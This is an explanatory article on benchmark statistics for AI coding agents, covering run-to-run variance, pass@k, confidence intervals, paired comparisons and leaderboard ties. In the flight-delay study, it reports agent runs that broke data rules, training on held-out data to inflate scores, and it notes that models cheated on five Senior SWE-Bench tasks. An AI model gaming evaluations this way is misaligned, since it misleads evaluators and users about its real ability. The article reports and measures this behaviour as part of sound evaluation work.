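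*EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build and then change 32 web applications, shows that variation between runs can differ among models of a similar age. Over three runs, Claude Fable 5's grade had a standard deviation of 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 each had about 0.025. Three runs are too few to rank models by stability, but they are enough to show that the 0.001 gap between the grades of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 is too small to distinguish from variation between runs.

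These results suggest that the spread between identical runs also appears on benchmarks other than SWE-bench Verified, but its size has to be measured for each one. A standard deviation from SWE-bench Verified would be far too small for most benchmarks in use in late 2026.

### Fifty-two runs on one task

A benchmark score is fairly stable because good and bad luck on different tasks partly cancel out. A single trial on a single task is much less informative. Conn (2026), in *DeltaSelect*, measured this using published DeepSWE benchmark results for 50 combinations of model and effort level, nearly all with four trials per task. For each task, Conn repeatedly drew one trial per combination at random and correlated the results with the combinations' scores on the whole benchmark. When solutions were scored by the share of new tests they passed, the correlation reached 0.5 in at least 95% of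 the draws on only 22 of the 113 tasks. With pass-or-fail scoring, only 11 tasks reached that level.

Someone who tries two agents on their own project is in a similar position. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied this case by repeating one task hundreds of times. The agent receives a working program that predicts whether a flight in the United States will leave at least 15 minutes late, and must improve it. It may train on 100,000 flights from 2005, check its progress on 100,000 flights from 2006 and run up to 40 experiments. The researchers score the final program on a million flights from 2006 that the agent never sees. The score is the AUC, the chance that the program ranks a random late flight above a random on-time one. The original program scored 0.7148.

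The main experiment paired three harnesses (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two open-weight models, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. Nearly every run improved the program. The average scores of the six pairings were within 0.0095 of one another, which is less than the median standard deviation among runs of the same pairing (0.0107). These figures exclude ten runs that broke the task's rules. Retraining the same finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002, so nearly all of the variation came from differences between the programs the agents wrote.

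Three runs were not enough to find the better harness. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka took pairs of harnesses running the same model and compared every set of three runs from one harness with every set of three from the other. The harness with the lower overall average scored higher in 28% to 44% of these comparisons; guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. This happened because the average of three runs has a standard deviation of about 0.006, which is larger than the largest gap between two harnesses on the same model (0.0053).

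The researchers also ran the three harnesses with GLM-5.3, a larger model than GLM-5.3 Flash. With about 150 runs on each side, the larger model was clearly better, by 0.0091. But if each model were run only once, the smaller one would still win 28% of the time. Averaging many runs can establish a difference that a user who tries each model once would often miss.

Identical runs can also vary in cost. In a preliminary study with three runs per pairing, the Hermes harness cost $0.24, $0.47 and $1.09 for the same job on the same model. Across the pairings with complete records, the most expensive run typically cost 2.2 times as much as the cheapest.

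This is a single task with a continuous score, and other tasks will have different spreads. The two models' providers could also have changed their software or redirected requests during the experiment. The researchers count such changes as part of the variation because they can affect any customer of a hosted model.

### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

Several trials per task also show how evenly an agent's successes are spread, through pass@k (at least one success in *k* trials) and pass^k (success in all *k*). An evaluator who has run *m* trials of a task and seen *c* successes can estimate both by considering every possible group of *k* trials:

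pass@k = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, which is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. The first formula subtracts from 1 the share of groups that contain only failures, and the second gives the share that contain only successes. The benchmark's result is the average over all tasks.

Suppose an agent solves a task in three of five trials, and *k* is 2. The five trials form ten pairs. One pair contains only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 1/10, or 90%. Three pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 3/10, or 30%. The table adds a task that the agent always solves and one that it never solves.

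| Successes in five trials | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 60% | 90% | 30% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 53.3% | 63.3% | 43.3% |

With few trials, treating the observed success rate as the true rate underestimates pass@k and overestimates pass^k on average, because the observed rate is uncertain. For the observed 60%, this shortcut gives 1 − 0.4², or 84%, for pass@2 and 0.6², or 36%, for pass^2.

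The shortcut is much less accurate when applied to a whole benchmark. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%. With that chance of success on every task, it would solve 88% of tasks at least once in five trials and 0.5% all five times. The actual figures were 52.9% for pass@5 and 15.5% for pass^5, because the agent had almost no chance on many tasks and was very reliable on others. The difference between the two, 37.4%, is the share of tasks on which five trials would give a mixture of successes and failures. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, pass@1 was 63.5%, pass@5 was 76.2% and pass^5 was 49.1%, so the mixed share was smaller, at 27.1%.

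The formulas work only if *m* counts independent trials. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) illustrates the error of entering the number of unit tests instead, using two hypothetical agents that each submit one solution and pass 40% of their tests. The formula gives a pass@5 of 97.6% for the agent that passes 4 of 10 tests and 100% for the one that passes 2 of 5, although neither has solved the task. The unit tests all check the same piece of code, so passing some of them is not evidence of what the agent would write on another attempt.

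Current agents also have large gaps between the two statistics. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of coding work beyond fixing issues, pass@3 was two to three times as high as pass^3. A better harness can raise pass@3 without raising pass^3. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) compared a harness called SimpleAgent with asking a model for its code in a single reply. On 17 tasks, SimpleAgent raised pass@3 for all six models compared, but pass^3 for only four. The highest pass^3 in the study was 78.8%, for Claude Opus 5 in another harness, OpenHands.

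The choice of statistic can change which model looks best. These are results from Vrdoljak and colleagues for three models:

| Model | Average score | Average of best trial in five | Tasks with full credit at least once | Tasks with full credit all five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3 | 80.9 | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 71.4 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5 | 66.7 | 25 | 1 |

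Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on more tasks than GPT-6 Astra, but Astra earned full credit in every trial on more tasks than Opus 5.5. Vrdoljak and colleagues point out that Opus 5.5 suits users who can collect several attempts and check them, while Astra suits users who need a single attempt to be right. With only five trials per task, the difference between 9 and 15 tasks is less certain than it looks in the table.

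### Averaging attempts and choosing among them

One way to use five attempts is to average their scores. The average still measures what a single attempt achieves, but more precisely, because its standard deviation is smaller than a single run's by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. Lucky and unlucky runs count equally, so the expected score stays the same.

If they instead submit the best of the five attempts, the expected score changes because they are now testing a larger system, made up of the agent, the number of attempts and a selector that picks the final answer. This method is called best-of-n. Its score is useful to anyone who would use the whole system, but it is not comparable with pass@1. A fair comparison also has to include the cost of the attempts that the selector rejects.

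The result depends heavily on the selector. For DeepSWE-preview, all five attempts succeed on 15.5% of tasks and all five fail on 47.1%, so the selector matters only for the remaining 37.4%. Picking at random would be right on about half of those, for a total of 34.4%, the same as a single attempt. A selector that was right on three quarters of them would reach 43.6%, and a perfect one would reach 52.9%. A selector could also do worse than chance, for instance by preferring long patches that look thorough but break something.

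Pass@k is therefore the score a perfect selector would achieve. The best-of-five column in the table above also assumes perfect selection, because the benchmark's own grader identified the best trial. A user has no such grader, so these scores measure the potential gain from good selection, not the results a user would get.

### Parallel attempts in the model launches of 2025

For a time, companies published scores of both kinds side by side. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, it reported SWE-bench Verified scores of 72.5% and 72.7%, along with "high compute" scores of 79.4% and 80.2%. For the higher scores, each model attempted every task several times in parallel. Anthropic discarded the patches that broke the repository's existing tests, and an internal scoring model chose among the rest.

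Selection added about 7 points to each score. The announcement doesn't give the number of attempts or describe the scoring model, so nobody outside the company could reproduce the result. The higher scores also make later progress look smaller. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in early 2026 was 80.9%, which is less than 1 point above Sonnet 4's 80.2% with selection but about 8 points above its 72.7% without it.

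### What a selector may see

Anthropic states that its method used no information from the hidden tests, a condition that such a score must meet to be meaningful. A legitimate selector can use anything a developer would have when the agent finishes: the issue, the code, the existing tests, any tests the agents wrote, and the patches themselves. It can't use the hidden tests or the developer's fix. If it ran each patch against the hidden tests and kept one that passed, the resulting score would be pass@k.

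The existing tests can show that a patch has broken something, but usually not that it has fixed the issue. In SWE-bench, the tests that detect the bug are hidden, and an empty patch would pass all the others. The selector therefore needs other evidence that a patch resolves the issue, such as the judgment of a model that reads it. Majority voting works for math problems with a single short answer but is harder to apply to code, because two correct patches can look completely different.

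The flight-delay task is unusual in having an excellent way to choose among repeated attempts. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka simulated running an agent several times, rejecting every program that broke the rules and keeping the one with the best score on the 2006 flights that the agents were allowed to use. Within each pairing, this score ranked the programs in almost the same order as their scores on the hidden flights. The median AUC of the chosen program was 0.0081 higher with three attempts than with one (95% interval 0.0063 to 0.0098), and 0.0136 higher with ten. Choosing by the hidden scores would have produced practically the same results.

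Three runs were thus enough to reliably produce a better program, but too few to show reliably which harness was better. Large variation between runs makes averages harder to compare, but it also raises the best score among several attempts. Most of the benefit of repeated attempts came from avoiding bad results. Going from one attempt to ten raised the 5th percentile of the chosen programs' scores by 0.0240 and the 95th percentile by 0.0076.

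The rule check was necessary because choosing runs by score favors anything that raises the score, including cheating. Ten of the 312 runs in the main experiment broke the rules about data. Five trained their program on the 2006 flights meant only for checking progress, and five computed features from the whole batch of flights they had to predict. These ten runs included the seven with the highest scores. The best score was 0.8293 with them and 0.7695 without them. A user who kept the highest-scoring program from many attempts would probably have chosen one that broke the rules.

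A selector can also be accurate for one purpose but poor for another. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested the same programs on a million flights from 2007, the advantage of choosing the best of three fell from 0.0081 to 0.0022. Results on 2006 flights predicted results on other 2006 flights almost perfectly, but predicted the following year's results only weakly.

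## How large must a gap between two models be to be more than chance?

If two agents each run a benchmark once and both score close to 50%, the gap between them usually has to reach about 12 points on 66 tasks, or about 4 points on 500 tasks, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. More runs lower these thresholds, but only to a limit, because scores also depend on which tasks were chosen. An agent that happens to suit the bugs in one benchmark might have scored lower on a different set of bugs.

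### Luck in the runs and luck in the tasks

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's tasks as a random draw from a very large population of similar tasks. The score then estimates how often the agent would succeed across that population. The score's standard error is the typical distance between this estimate and the true success rate.

Let *pᵢ* be the agent's chance of solving task *i*. If the agent attempts the task *m* times, its average result there varies around *pᵢ* with a variance of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)/*m*. The chances themselves differ between tasks, with a variance of Var(*pᵢ*). The two variances add up, and averaging over *N* tasks divides the total by *N*:

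SE² = Var(*pᵢ*)/*N* + E[*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)]/(*N* × *m*)

E[…] is the average over tasks. Extra runs increase *m*, which shrinks only the run-to-run term on the right. Shrinking the task-sampling term, Var(*pᵢ*)/*N*, requires more tasks.

For example, an agent might always solve a third of a benchmark's 66 tasks, never solve another third, and solve each of the rest half the time. Its expected score is 50%. Var(*pᵢ*) is 1/6, because *pᵢ* is 0.5 away from the average for two thirds of the tasks and equal to it for the rest. E[*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)] is 1/12, because only the uncertain third contributes, at 0.25 per task. The standard error is therefore 6.2 points with one run, 5.3 with five and 5.0 with unlimited runs.

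If the comparison concerns only these 66 tasks, the standard error doesn't include the task-sampling term. It is then 3.6 points with one run and 1.6 with five, and it approaches zero as the number of runs grows.

The table shows standard errors, in points, for benchmarks of other sizes with the same mix of tasks. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction.

| Tasks | Benchmark of this size | One run | Five runs | Unlimited runs | These tasks only, one run | These tasks only, five runs |
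|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | FrontierSWE v2 | 8.6 | 7.3 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| 66 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 6.2 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 113 | DeepSWE | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 500 | SWE-bench Verified | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 731 | SWE-bench Pro, public set | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

Halving the error takes four times as many tasks. The figures for 34 tasks are probably too high for FrontierSWE, because it gives partial credit.

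For a single run, the mix of tasks doesn't affect the variance of the score. The two terms always add up to *P*(1 − *P*)/*N*, where *P* is the expected score, so the score and the number of tasks are enough to calculate the standard error. But the mix does determine how much extra runs reduce the variance. In the example, unlimited runs remove a third of it. In a case Miller works through, where the chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, unlimited runs remove two thirds, and four runs remove half.

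Miller also shows why lowering the temperature is no substitute for more runs. It can make the model always or never solve tasks that it would otherwise solve some of the time, which converts run-to-run variance into task-sampling variance. In a true-or-false example where the model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, setting the temperature to 0 triples the task-sampling variance, which more runs cannot reduce.

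### Why published intervals look narrow

The smaller standard error indicates how much the score might change if someone repeated the test on the same tasks. The larger one indicates how much it might change on other tasks of the same kind, which is usually what a person choosing a model wants to know.

Many leaderboards publish only the smaller interval, which covers only run-to-run variation. According to Epoch AI, the DeepSWE leaderboard does this. Claude Opus 5.5's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 64.8% ± 3.1 points, also has a margin of this kind. If that margin is a 95% interval, the run-to-run variance per task is about 0.083. A score of 64.8% implies a total variance of 0.228, which leaves about 0.146 for differences between tasks. The standard error for a new set of tasks would then be 5.0 points and the 95% interval ±9.7 points, about three times the published margin.

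On the 100 tasks of Vrdoljak and colleagues, each run five times, the intervals are at most ±1.9 points when they account only for variation between runs, and ±3.3 to ±5.5 points when they also account for the choice of tasks. Most of the uncertainty that remained after five runs per task therefore came from which tasks were chosen.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls it incorrect to use rerun-only intervals as a benchmark's confidence intervals, and gives Terminal-Bench as an example. These intervals accurately describe how much a score varies when a model reruns the same tasks. They become misleading when a leaderboard prints them next to a ranking and readers take them as evidence about which model is better in general.

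### Is a benchmark a random sample?

The larger standard error assumes that the tasks are a random sample, and no benchmark draws its tasks that way. Benchmark authors choose projects they know, discard tasks that are too easy and repair or remove the ones that cause trouble. The population is hypothetical, so a skeptic can reasonably doubt that an error calculated for it means anything. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that inferring performance on unseen data from a benchmark score is valid only under assumptions that connect the two, such as that the test data come from a fixed distribution. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) avoids this inference by treating a fixed evaluation set as the whole population of interest, which it describes as natural in benchmarking.

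Wang accepts the fixed view when the tasks themselves are the goal, as with a driving test whose questions are public or a famous open problem in mathematics. The tasks in coding benchmarks rarely are. Developers have already fixed the bugs in SWE-bench, so those bugs are useful only for estimating how well an agent would fix others.

Hand-picking tasks also makes a score a less certain guide to other work. If a benchmark contains too many Python projects, its score may be wrong for Java however many tasks it has, and no standard error accounts for that bias. The larger figure is therefore better treated as a rough minimum for the uncertainty, and a user whose work is very different from the benchmark's tasks has reason to allow for more.

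### Comparing two models task by task

If two models ran on different sets of tasks, the standard error of the gap between their scores would be √(SE_A² + SE_B²). Models on the same benchmark share their tasks, and most tasks that are hard for one are hard for the other. A paired comparison takes the difference in score on each task, which cancels out the shared difficulty.

With one pass-or-fail trial per task, only the tasks that exactly one model solved affect the gap. If A alone solved *a* tasks and B alone solved *b*, then

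gap = (*a* − *b*)/*N*

SE² = [(*a* + *b*)/*N* − gap²]/*N*

Suppose a benchmark has 95 tasks, and model A solves 33 of them and model B solves 29. Both models solve 19 of the same tasks, so A alone solves 14 and B alone solves 10. The gap is 4.2 points with a standard error of 5.1, and the 95% interval for A's true lead runs from −5.9 to +14.3 points. Without pairing the results by task, the standard error would be 6.8 points.

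The sign test, also called the exact McNemar test, gives a similar answer without the imaginary population of tasks. It assumes that each model was equally likely to win each of the 24 tasks where they differ. If so, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 10 occurs 54% of the time. The split would have to be at least 18 to 6, a gap of 12.6 points, for that probability to fall below 5%.

Pairing helps most when two models solve nearly the same tasks. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines the public results for SWE-bench Verified, where the top two entries each solved 396 of the 500 tasks. They had 378 solved tasks and 86 failed tasks in common, so each solved 18 that the other missed. By the formula above, the standard error of the gap is 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.6 without pairing.

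A paired comparison needs the result on every task, which many model announcements leave out. Without those results, the standard error of one model's single-run score can serve as an estimate, because Wang found that it is usually close to the paired standard error of the gap, based on more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks. In the 95-task example, this estimate is 4.9 points, and the full calculation gives 5.1. For the top two SWE-bench entries, it is 1.8 points instead of 1.2, so it can overestimate the standard error when two agents are very similar. Doubling the single-run figures in the table above gives a rough threshold for each benchmark, including the 12 points for 66 tasks and the 4 points for 500.

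### The three-way tie on Senior SWE-Bench

In July 2026, three models from two companies tied for first place on Senior SWE-Bench. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports the tasteful rate for 95 of the 100 tasks. Snorkel AI left out the other five because top models successfully cheated on them.

| Model | Effort | Tasks solved | Score | Output cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
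| Claude Fable 5 | high | 33 | 34.7% | $2.98 |
| Claude Opus 5 | high | 33 | 34.7% | $1.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | xhigh | 33 | 34.7% | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | max | 29 | 30.5% | $3.43 |
| GPT-5.5 | xhigh | 28 | 29.5% | $0.53 |

Snorkel AI ran three trials per task and used pass@3 to rank the tied models. The scores in the table match whole numbers of tasks, so each seems to be based on one trial per task rather than an average of all three.

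The three leaders each solved 33 tasks, but not the same ones. All three solved 13 tasks and at least one solved 55, so exactly two solved 18 and only one solved 24. On average, two leaders both solved 19 tasks, and each solved 14 that the other missed. The standard error of the gap between two leaders is therefore about 5.6 points, so a tie in this test is compatible with a true difference of up to about 11 points in either direction.

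The evidence is weak for Ehrenberg's claim that the three leaders "stand alone", more than 4 points ahead of the rest. Opus 4.8 is four tasks behind, and the announcement doesn't show how its solved tasks overlap with those of the leaders. One possibility is the 14 to 10 split in the 95-task example above. The strongest case for a leader would be a split of 4 to 0, with every task that Opus 4.8 solved among the leader's 33, but even then the sign test gives a probability of 12.5%. For GPT-5.5, five tasks behind, the best case is 6.3%. On these single-trial counts, no pattern of overlap could bring the probability for either model below the usual 5% threshold.

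The tie in scores gives a buyer no reason to pay three times as much for Fable 5's output as for Sol's. The test is too small to rule out a real advantage for either model, but a user who needs to know could spend the savings on a trial with their own tasks.

On Snorkel AI's later leaderboard, Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra 39.3% to 36.8%. With about 100 tasks, a single run at that level has a standard error of about 5 points, twice the 2.5-point gap. Averaging several trials reduces this error, but not enough to make the lead convincing.

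### How many runs or tasks a comparison needs

Before running a benchmark, an evaluator can calculate the smallest gap it is likely to detect. The usual standard is an 80% chance of finding a real gap (the test's power), with a 5% chance of reporting one where none exists. Miller's formula for a paired comparison with *m* runs of each model is

detectable gap = 2.8 × √[(ω² + σ_A²/*m* + σ_B²/*m*)/*N*]

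2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% error rate, and 0.84, for the 80% power. σ_A² and σ_B² are the two models' run-to-run variances per task. ω² is the variance across tasks of the difference between their chances of success, and it is small when the same tasks are hard for both models.

The next table is for two models tested on the same mix of tasks as in the 66-task example. It assumes that the two models' chances of solving each task have a correlation of 0.75 across tasks, which makes the single-run results agree with Wang's rule.

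| Tasks | One run each | Five runs each | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 24.0 points | 16.4 | 13.9 |
| 66 | 17.2 | 11.8 | 10.0 |
| 113 | 13.2 | 9.0 | 7.6 |
| 500 | 6.3 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| 731 | 5.2 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

These gaps are larger than the rough thresholds given earlier because, when the true gap equals the threshold, the measured gap falls below it in about half of all tests. Miller's example, with models that have no run-to-run variation, needs 969 questions to detect a gap of 3 points. Benchmarks with 34 to 150 tasks can reliably detect only large differences between models.

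Extra runs reduce the error in a comparison between two models more than the error in a single model's score. On 66 tasks, unlimited runs would cut the error of one model's score by about a fifth and the detectable gap between two models by about two fifths. Pairing the two models' results by task removes much of the variation between tasks, so run-to-run variation makes up more of what remains. Wang finds this pattern on most benchmarks. One test compared two versions of a model, trained from the same starting point, on SWE-bench Verified. The task-sampling error of the gap was about a sixth of the run-to-run error. The gap was 1.7 standard errors with one result per task, and 3.5 after averaging over five successive stages of training.

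An evaluator who cares only about the benchmark's own tasks can detect smaller gaps by adding runs. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points on SWE-bench Verified. They calculate that, with this much variation, detecting a 5-point gap takes 2 runs of each agent, a 2-point gap takes 9, and a 1-point gap takes 36. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

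Smaller benchmarks need more runs. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where the standard deviation is about 3.5 points per run, detecting a 3-point gap takes about 22 runs of each agent. Opus 5.5 leads Sonnet 5.5 by 3.0 points after five runs. If both scores have the same margin of error, that lead is 1.3 standard errors, which is weak evidence that Opus 5.5 is better even on these 66 tasks. At the cost of the leaderboard run, 22 runs of Opus 5.5 alone would cost about $21,000, and they still wouldn't show that the lead holds on other tasks.

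A comparison on a single task takes even more runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that it would take 39 to 113 runs of each harness to reliably compare harnesses that differ by as much as those in their flight-delay experiment.

### Tasks from the same repository

The formulas so far assume that tasks are independent. But tasks from one repository share a language, a code style and a set of tests, so an agent that does well on one is more likely to do well on the others. Ten tasks from one repository therefore provide less information than ten from different repositories. The usual correction is a clustered standard error, which adds a term for the correlation between results in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the unclustered one.

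The effect is weaker in code. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, analyzed 129 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified. For the median submission, differences between repositories explained 3.4% of the variance in results. This share, written ρ, determines the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance:

design effect = 1 + (tasks per repository − 1) × ρ

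Even a small ρ matters when each repository supplies many tasks. The table applies Qiu's 3.4% to five benchmarks, treating all repositories in a benchmark as if they supplied the same number of tasks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Repositories | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, public set | 731 | 11 | 3.2 | about 230 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 12 | 2.4 | about 210 |
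| FrontierCode | 150 | 36 | 1.1 | about 135 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 91 | 1.0 | about 112 |
| Senior SWE-Bench | 100 | 12 | 1.2 | about 80 |

SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks thus provide about twice as much information about performance on new repositories as DeepSWE's 113, even though there are more than six times as many of them. The true ρ could be higher or lower on the four benchmarks that Qiu didn't study, and the design effect would be larger if some repositories had more tasks than others.

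Clustering probably matters less for the gap between two models than for either model's score. When Qiu adjusted for task difficulty, the median ρ fell from 3.4% to 1.2%, so much of the repository effect comes from some projects having harder tasks. That difficulty affects both models and largely cancels in a paired comparison. Clustering can still affect the gap if one model is especially good at a particular project.

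Ordinary clustered methods work badly with few repositories, because they have to estimate the differences between repositories from the benchmark itself. Qiu tested one of them, the cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole repositories and recalculates the score. On 40 tasks from eight repositories, its 95% intervals contained the true score 91% of the time. This fell to 53% with two repositories and zero with one. When Qiu instead estimated ρ from other systems' published results and widened the ordinary interval accordingly, the intervals contained the true score 94% or 95% of the time. Estimating ρ from three earlier submissions worked nearly as well as using ten.

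A team that tests agents on a small subset of a benchmark can get a more precise result from the same number of tasks by spreading them over many repositories. Forty tasks from two repositories gave about as much precision as 26 tasks picked at random from all 500.

### Better intervals for small benchmarks

The usual 95% interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that this approximation is unreliable with fewer than a few hundred tasks. In their simulations, 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time with 100 tasks, and less often with fewer.

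The approximation fails most visibly near 0% and 100%. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that a model solved none of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 before extra training and 5 afterwards. The usual formula gives the first score a standard error of zero, but failing 66 tasks doesn't show that a model could never solve one.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which avoids this:

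[*P* + *z*²/2*N* ± *z* × √(*P*(1 − *P*)/*N* + *z*²/4*N*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*N*), with *z* = 1.96

For 0 successes out of 66, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0% to 5.5%. For 5 out of 66, it runs from 3.3% to 16.5%, while the usual formula gives 1.2% to 14.0%. A Bayesian interval works about as well. It starts by treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the observed successes and failures. For 0 out of 66, its upper end is 5.4%.

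The training study uses a related interval for the difference between two scores. The gain on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is 7.6 points, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 16.5. On SWE-bench Pro, the model went from solving 439 of 731 tasks to solving 474, a gain of 4.8 points with an interval from −0.2 to 9.7. The evidence for a gain is slightly stronger on Terminal-Bench 4.0, even though it has far fewer tasks, because the gain there is larger and scores near zero vary less. Both intervals treat the two runs as if they used different tasks. A paired analysis, which compares the runs task by task, would probably narrow both intervals and might well have excluded zero on SWE-bench Pro.

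In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only the Bayesian methods reached their stated accuracy for paired comparisons on up to 100 tasks. Critics object that the results of such methods depend on the starting assumption, so Bowyer and colleagues also tested their intervals in cases where that assumption was wrong. They report that the intervals generally still did no worse than the usual ones.

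For a benchmark with about 100 tasks and scores in the middle of the range, the correction is small. An interval that contains the true value 92.5% of the time is about 10% too narrow, whereas ignoring the uncertainty from the choice of tasks made the Opus 5.5 interval three times too narrow. The special methods matter most for very small benchmarks and for scores near 0% or 100%.

A benchmark with few tasks remains small however many times each task is run. Opus 5.5 succeeded in 214 of 330 trials, but those trials covered only 66 tasks. A formula that treats the trials as independent gives a standard error of 2.6 points. This overstates the uncertainty if the same 66 tasks are run again, where the standard error is 1.6 points, and understates it for new tasks, where it is 5.0 points. Miller's remedy is to average the trials for each task, then calculate the standard error from the 66 averages.

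### Ranking many models at once

A leaderboard compares many pairs of models at once, which makes it more likely that at least one gap will look real by chance. Ten models form 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about two false differences on average. Picking the most striking gap after seeing the table also makes a false difference more likely, as does choosing each model's best effort level after seeing its scores.

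Holm's correction makes the test stricter in proportion to the number of comparisons. With 45 comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/45, the next below 0.05/44, and so on until one fails. Liu and colleagues applied it to the top thirty entries on SWE-bench Verified, which form 435 pairs. The correction reduced the number of pairs that differed significantly from 194 to 41.

None of the 29 pairs of neighbors in that top thirty differed significantly, even without a correction. The median gap between neighbors was one task, while the median number of tasks that only one model in the pair solved was 61. The same test found significant differences in 14 of 23 neighboring pairs on the full SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 tasks and entries ranging from 0.2% to 52.6%. The test can therefore detect differences when scores are far enough apart, but the gaps at the top of SWE-bench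 Verified are too small.

An alternative to ranking models is to sort them into tiers. From the top of the list down, each model joins the current tier unless it is significantly worse than that tier's leader, in which case it starts a new one. The tiers depend on the correction for multiple comparisons. Liu and colleagues get three tiers of 8, 12 and 10 entries without a correction, and two tiers of 19 and 11 with Holm's. Models in the same tier aren't necessarily equal. Model A may be indistinguishable from B, and B from C, while A is clearly better than C.

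*Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) groups agents into tiers using a test designed for many comparisons. The test repeatedly shuffles the agents' names within each task to estimate how large the biggest gap between any two agents would be by chance. An observed gap is significant only if it is unusually large compared with those chance gaps. On SWE-bench Verified, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 6.3 points, but the top ten agents span only 3.6 points. On both SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0, the top ten form a single tier, and none of their 45 pairs differs significantly after Holm's correction.

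More tasks and more runs would help, but they are expensive. Grading how good a solution is, instead of only whether it passes, is a cheaper way to get more information from each trial. *UserSWE* (2026) tested eleven agents on 72 tasks in which a simulated user responds to their work. Its graded score separated 17 of the 55 pairs of agents, while pass-or-fail scoring of the same tasks separated only 5. Dong and colleagues found a similar effect on ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests. The contest scores divide the top ten models into three tiers, but counting only whether each model beat the median human puts all ten in the same tier.

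Graded scores don't always separate models better than pass-or-fail scores. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, Dong and colleagues found four tiers among the top ten with pass-or-fail scoring by medals, but three with their graded score, because a few competitions with extreme scores added more noise than information. Graded scores also require something to measure, such as speed or accuracy. They found such a quantity in the tests for 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and in none of the 30 SWE-bench Verified tasks they sampled.

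## What else differs between two reported scores?

Even a gap too large to be due to chance can come from something other than the models. Two evaluators may use the same reasoning effort, budget and number of attempts but run different harnesses, leave out different tasks, treat refusals differently or accept different solutions. Their containers may also differ in memory, which alone moved Anthropic's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 6 points.

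### Company harnesses and a minimal one

Claude Code has separate tools for searching and editing files, sends long instructions with every request and condenses the conversation when it grows too long. mini-SWE-agent uses a plain command line and ends the trial when the conversation no longer fits in the context window.

The next table shows models that ran in both kinds of harness. The two older Claude results come from *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harness design. Liu and Han (2026) measured Opus 5.5 in *What Does a Harness Buy?*. Anthropic gives the GPT-5.5 scores in its system card for Claude Fable 5.

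| Model | Benchmark | mini-SWE-agent | Company's harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | 52.8 | 63.7 | 10.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | SWE-bench Verified | 64.9 | 72.7 | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | SWE-bench Verified, 391 tasks | 93.1 | 95.1 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 81 or 83 | 83.4 | 0.4 to 2.4 |

Newer models may depend less on the harness, but a model that already solves 93% of the tasks also has little room to improve. The leaderboard's maintainers measured GPT-5.5 at 81% in mini-SWE-agent, and Anthropic measured it at 83%, both at xhigh effort. This difference between operators is about as large as the gap between the harnesses.

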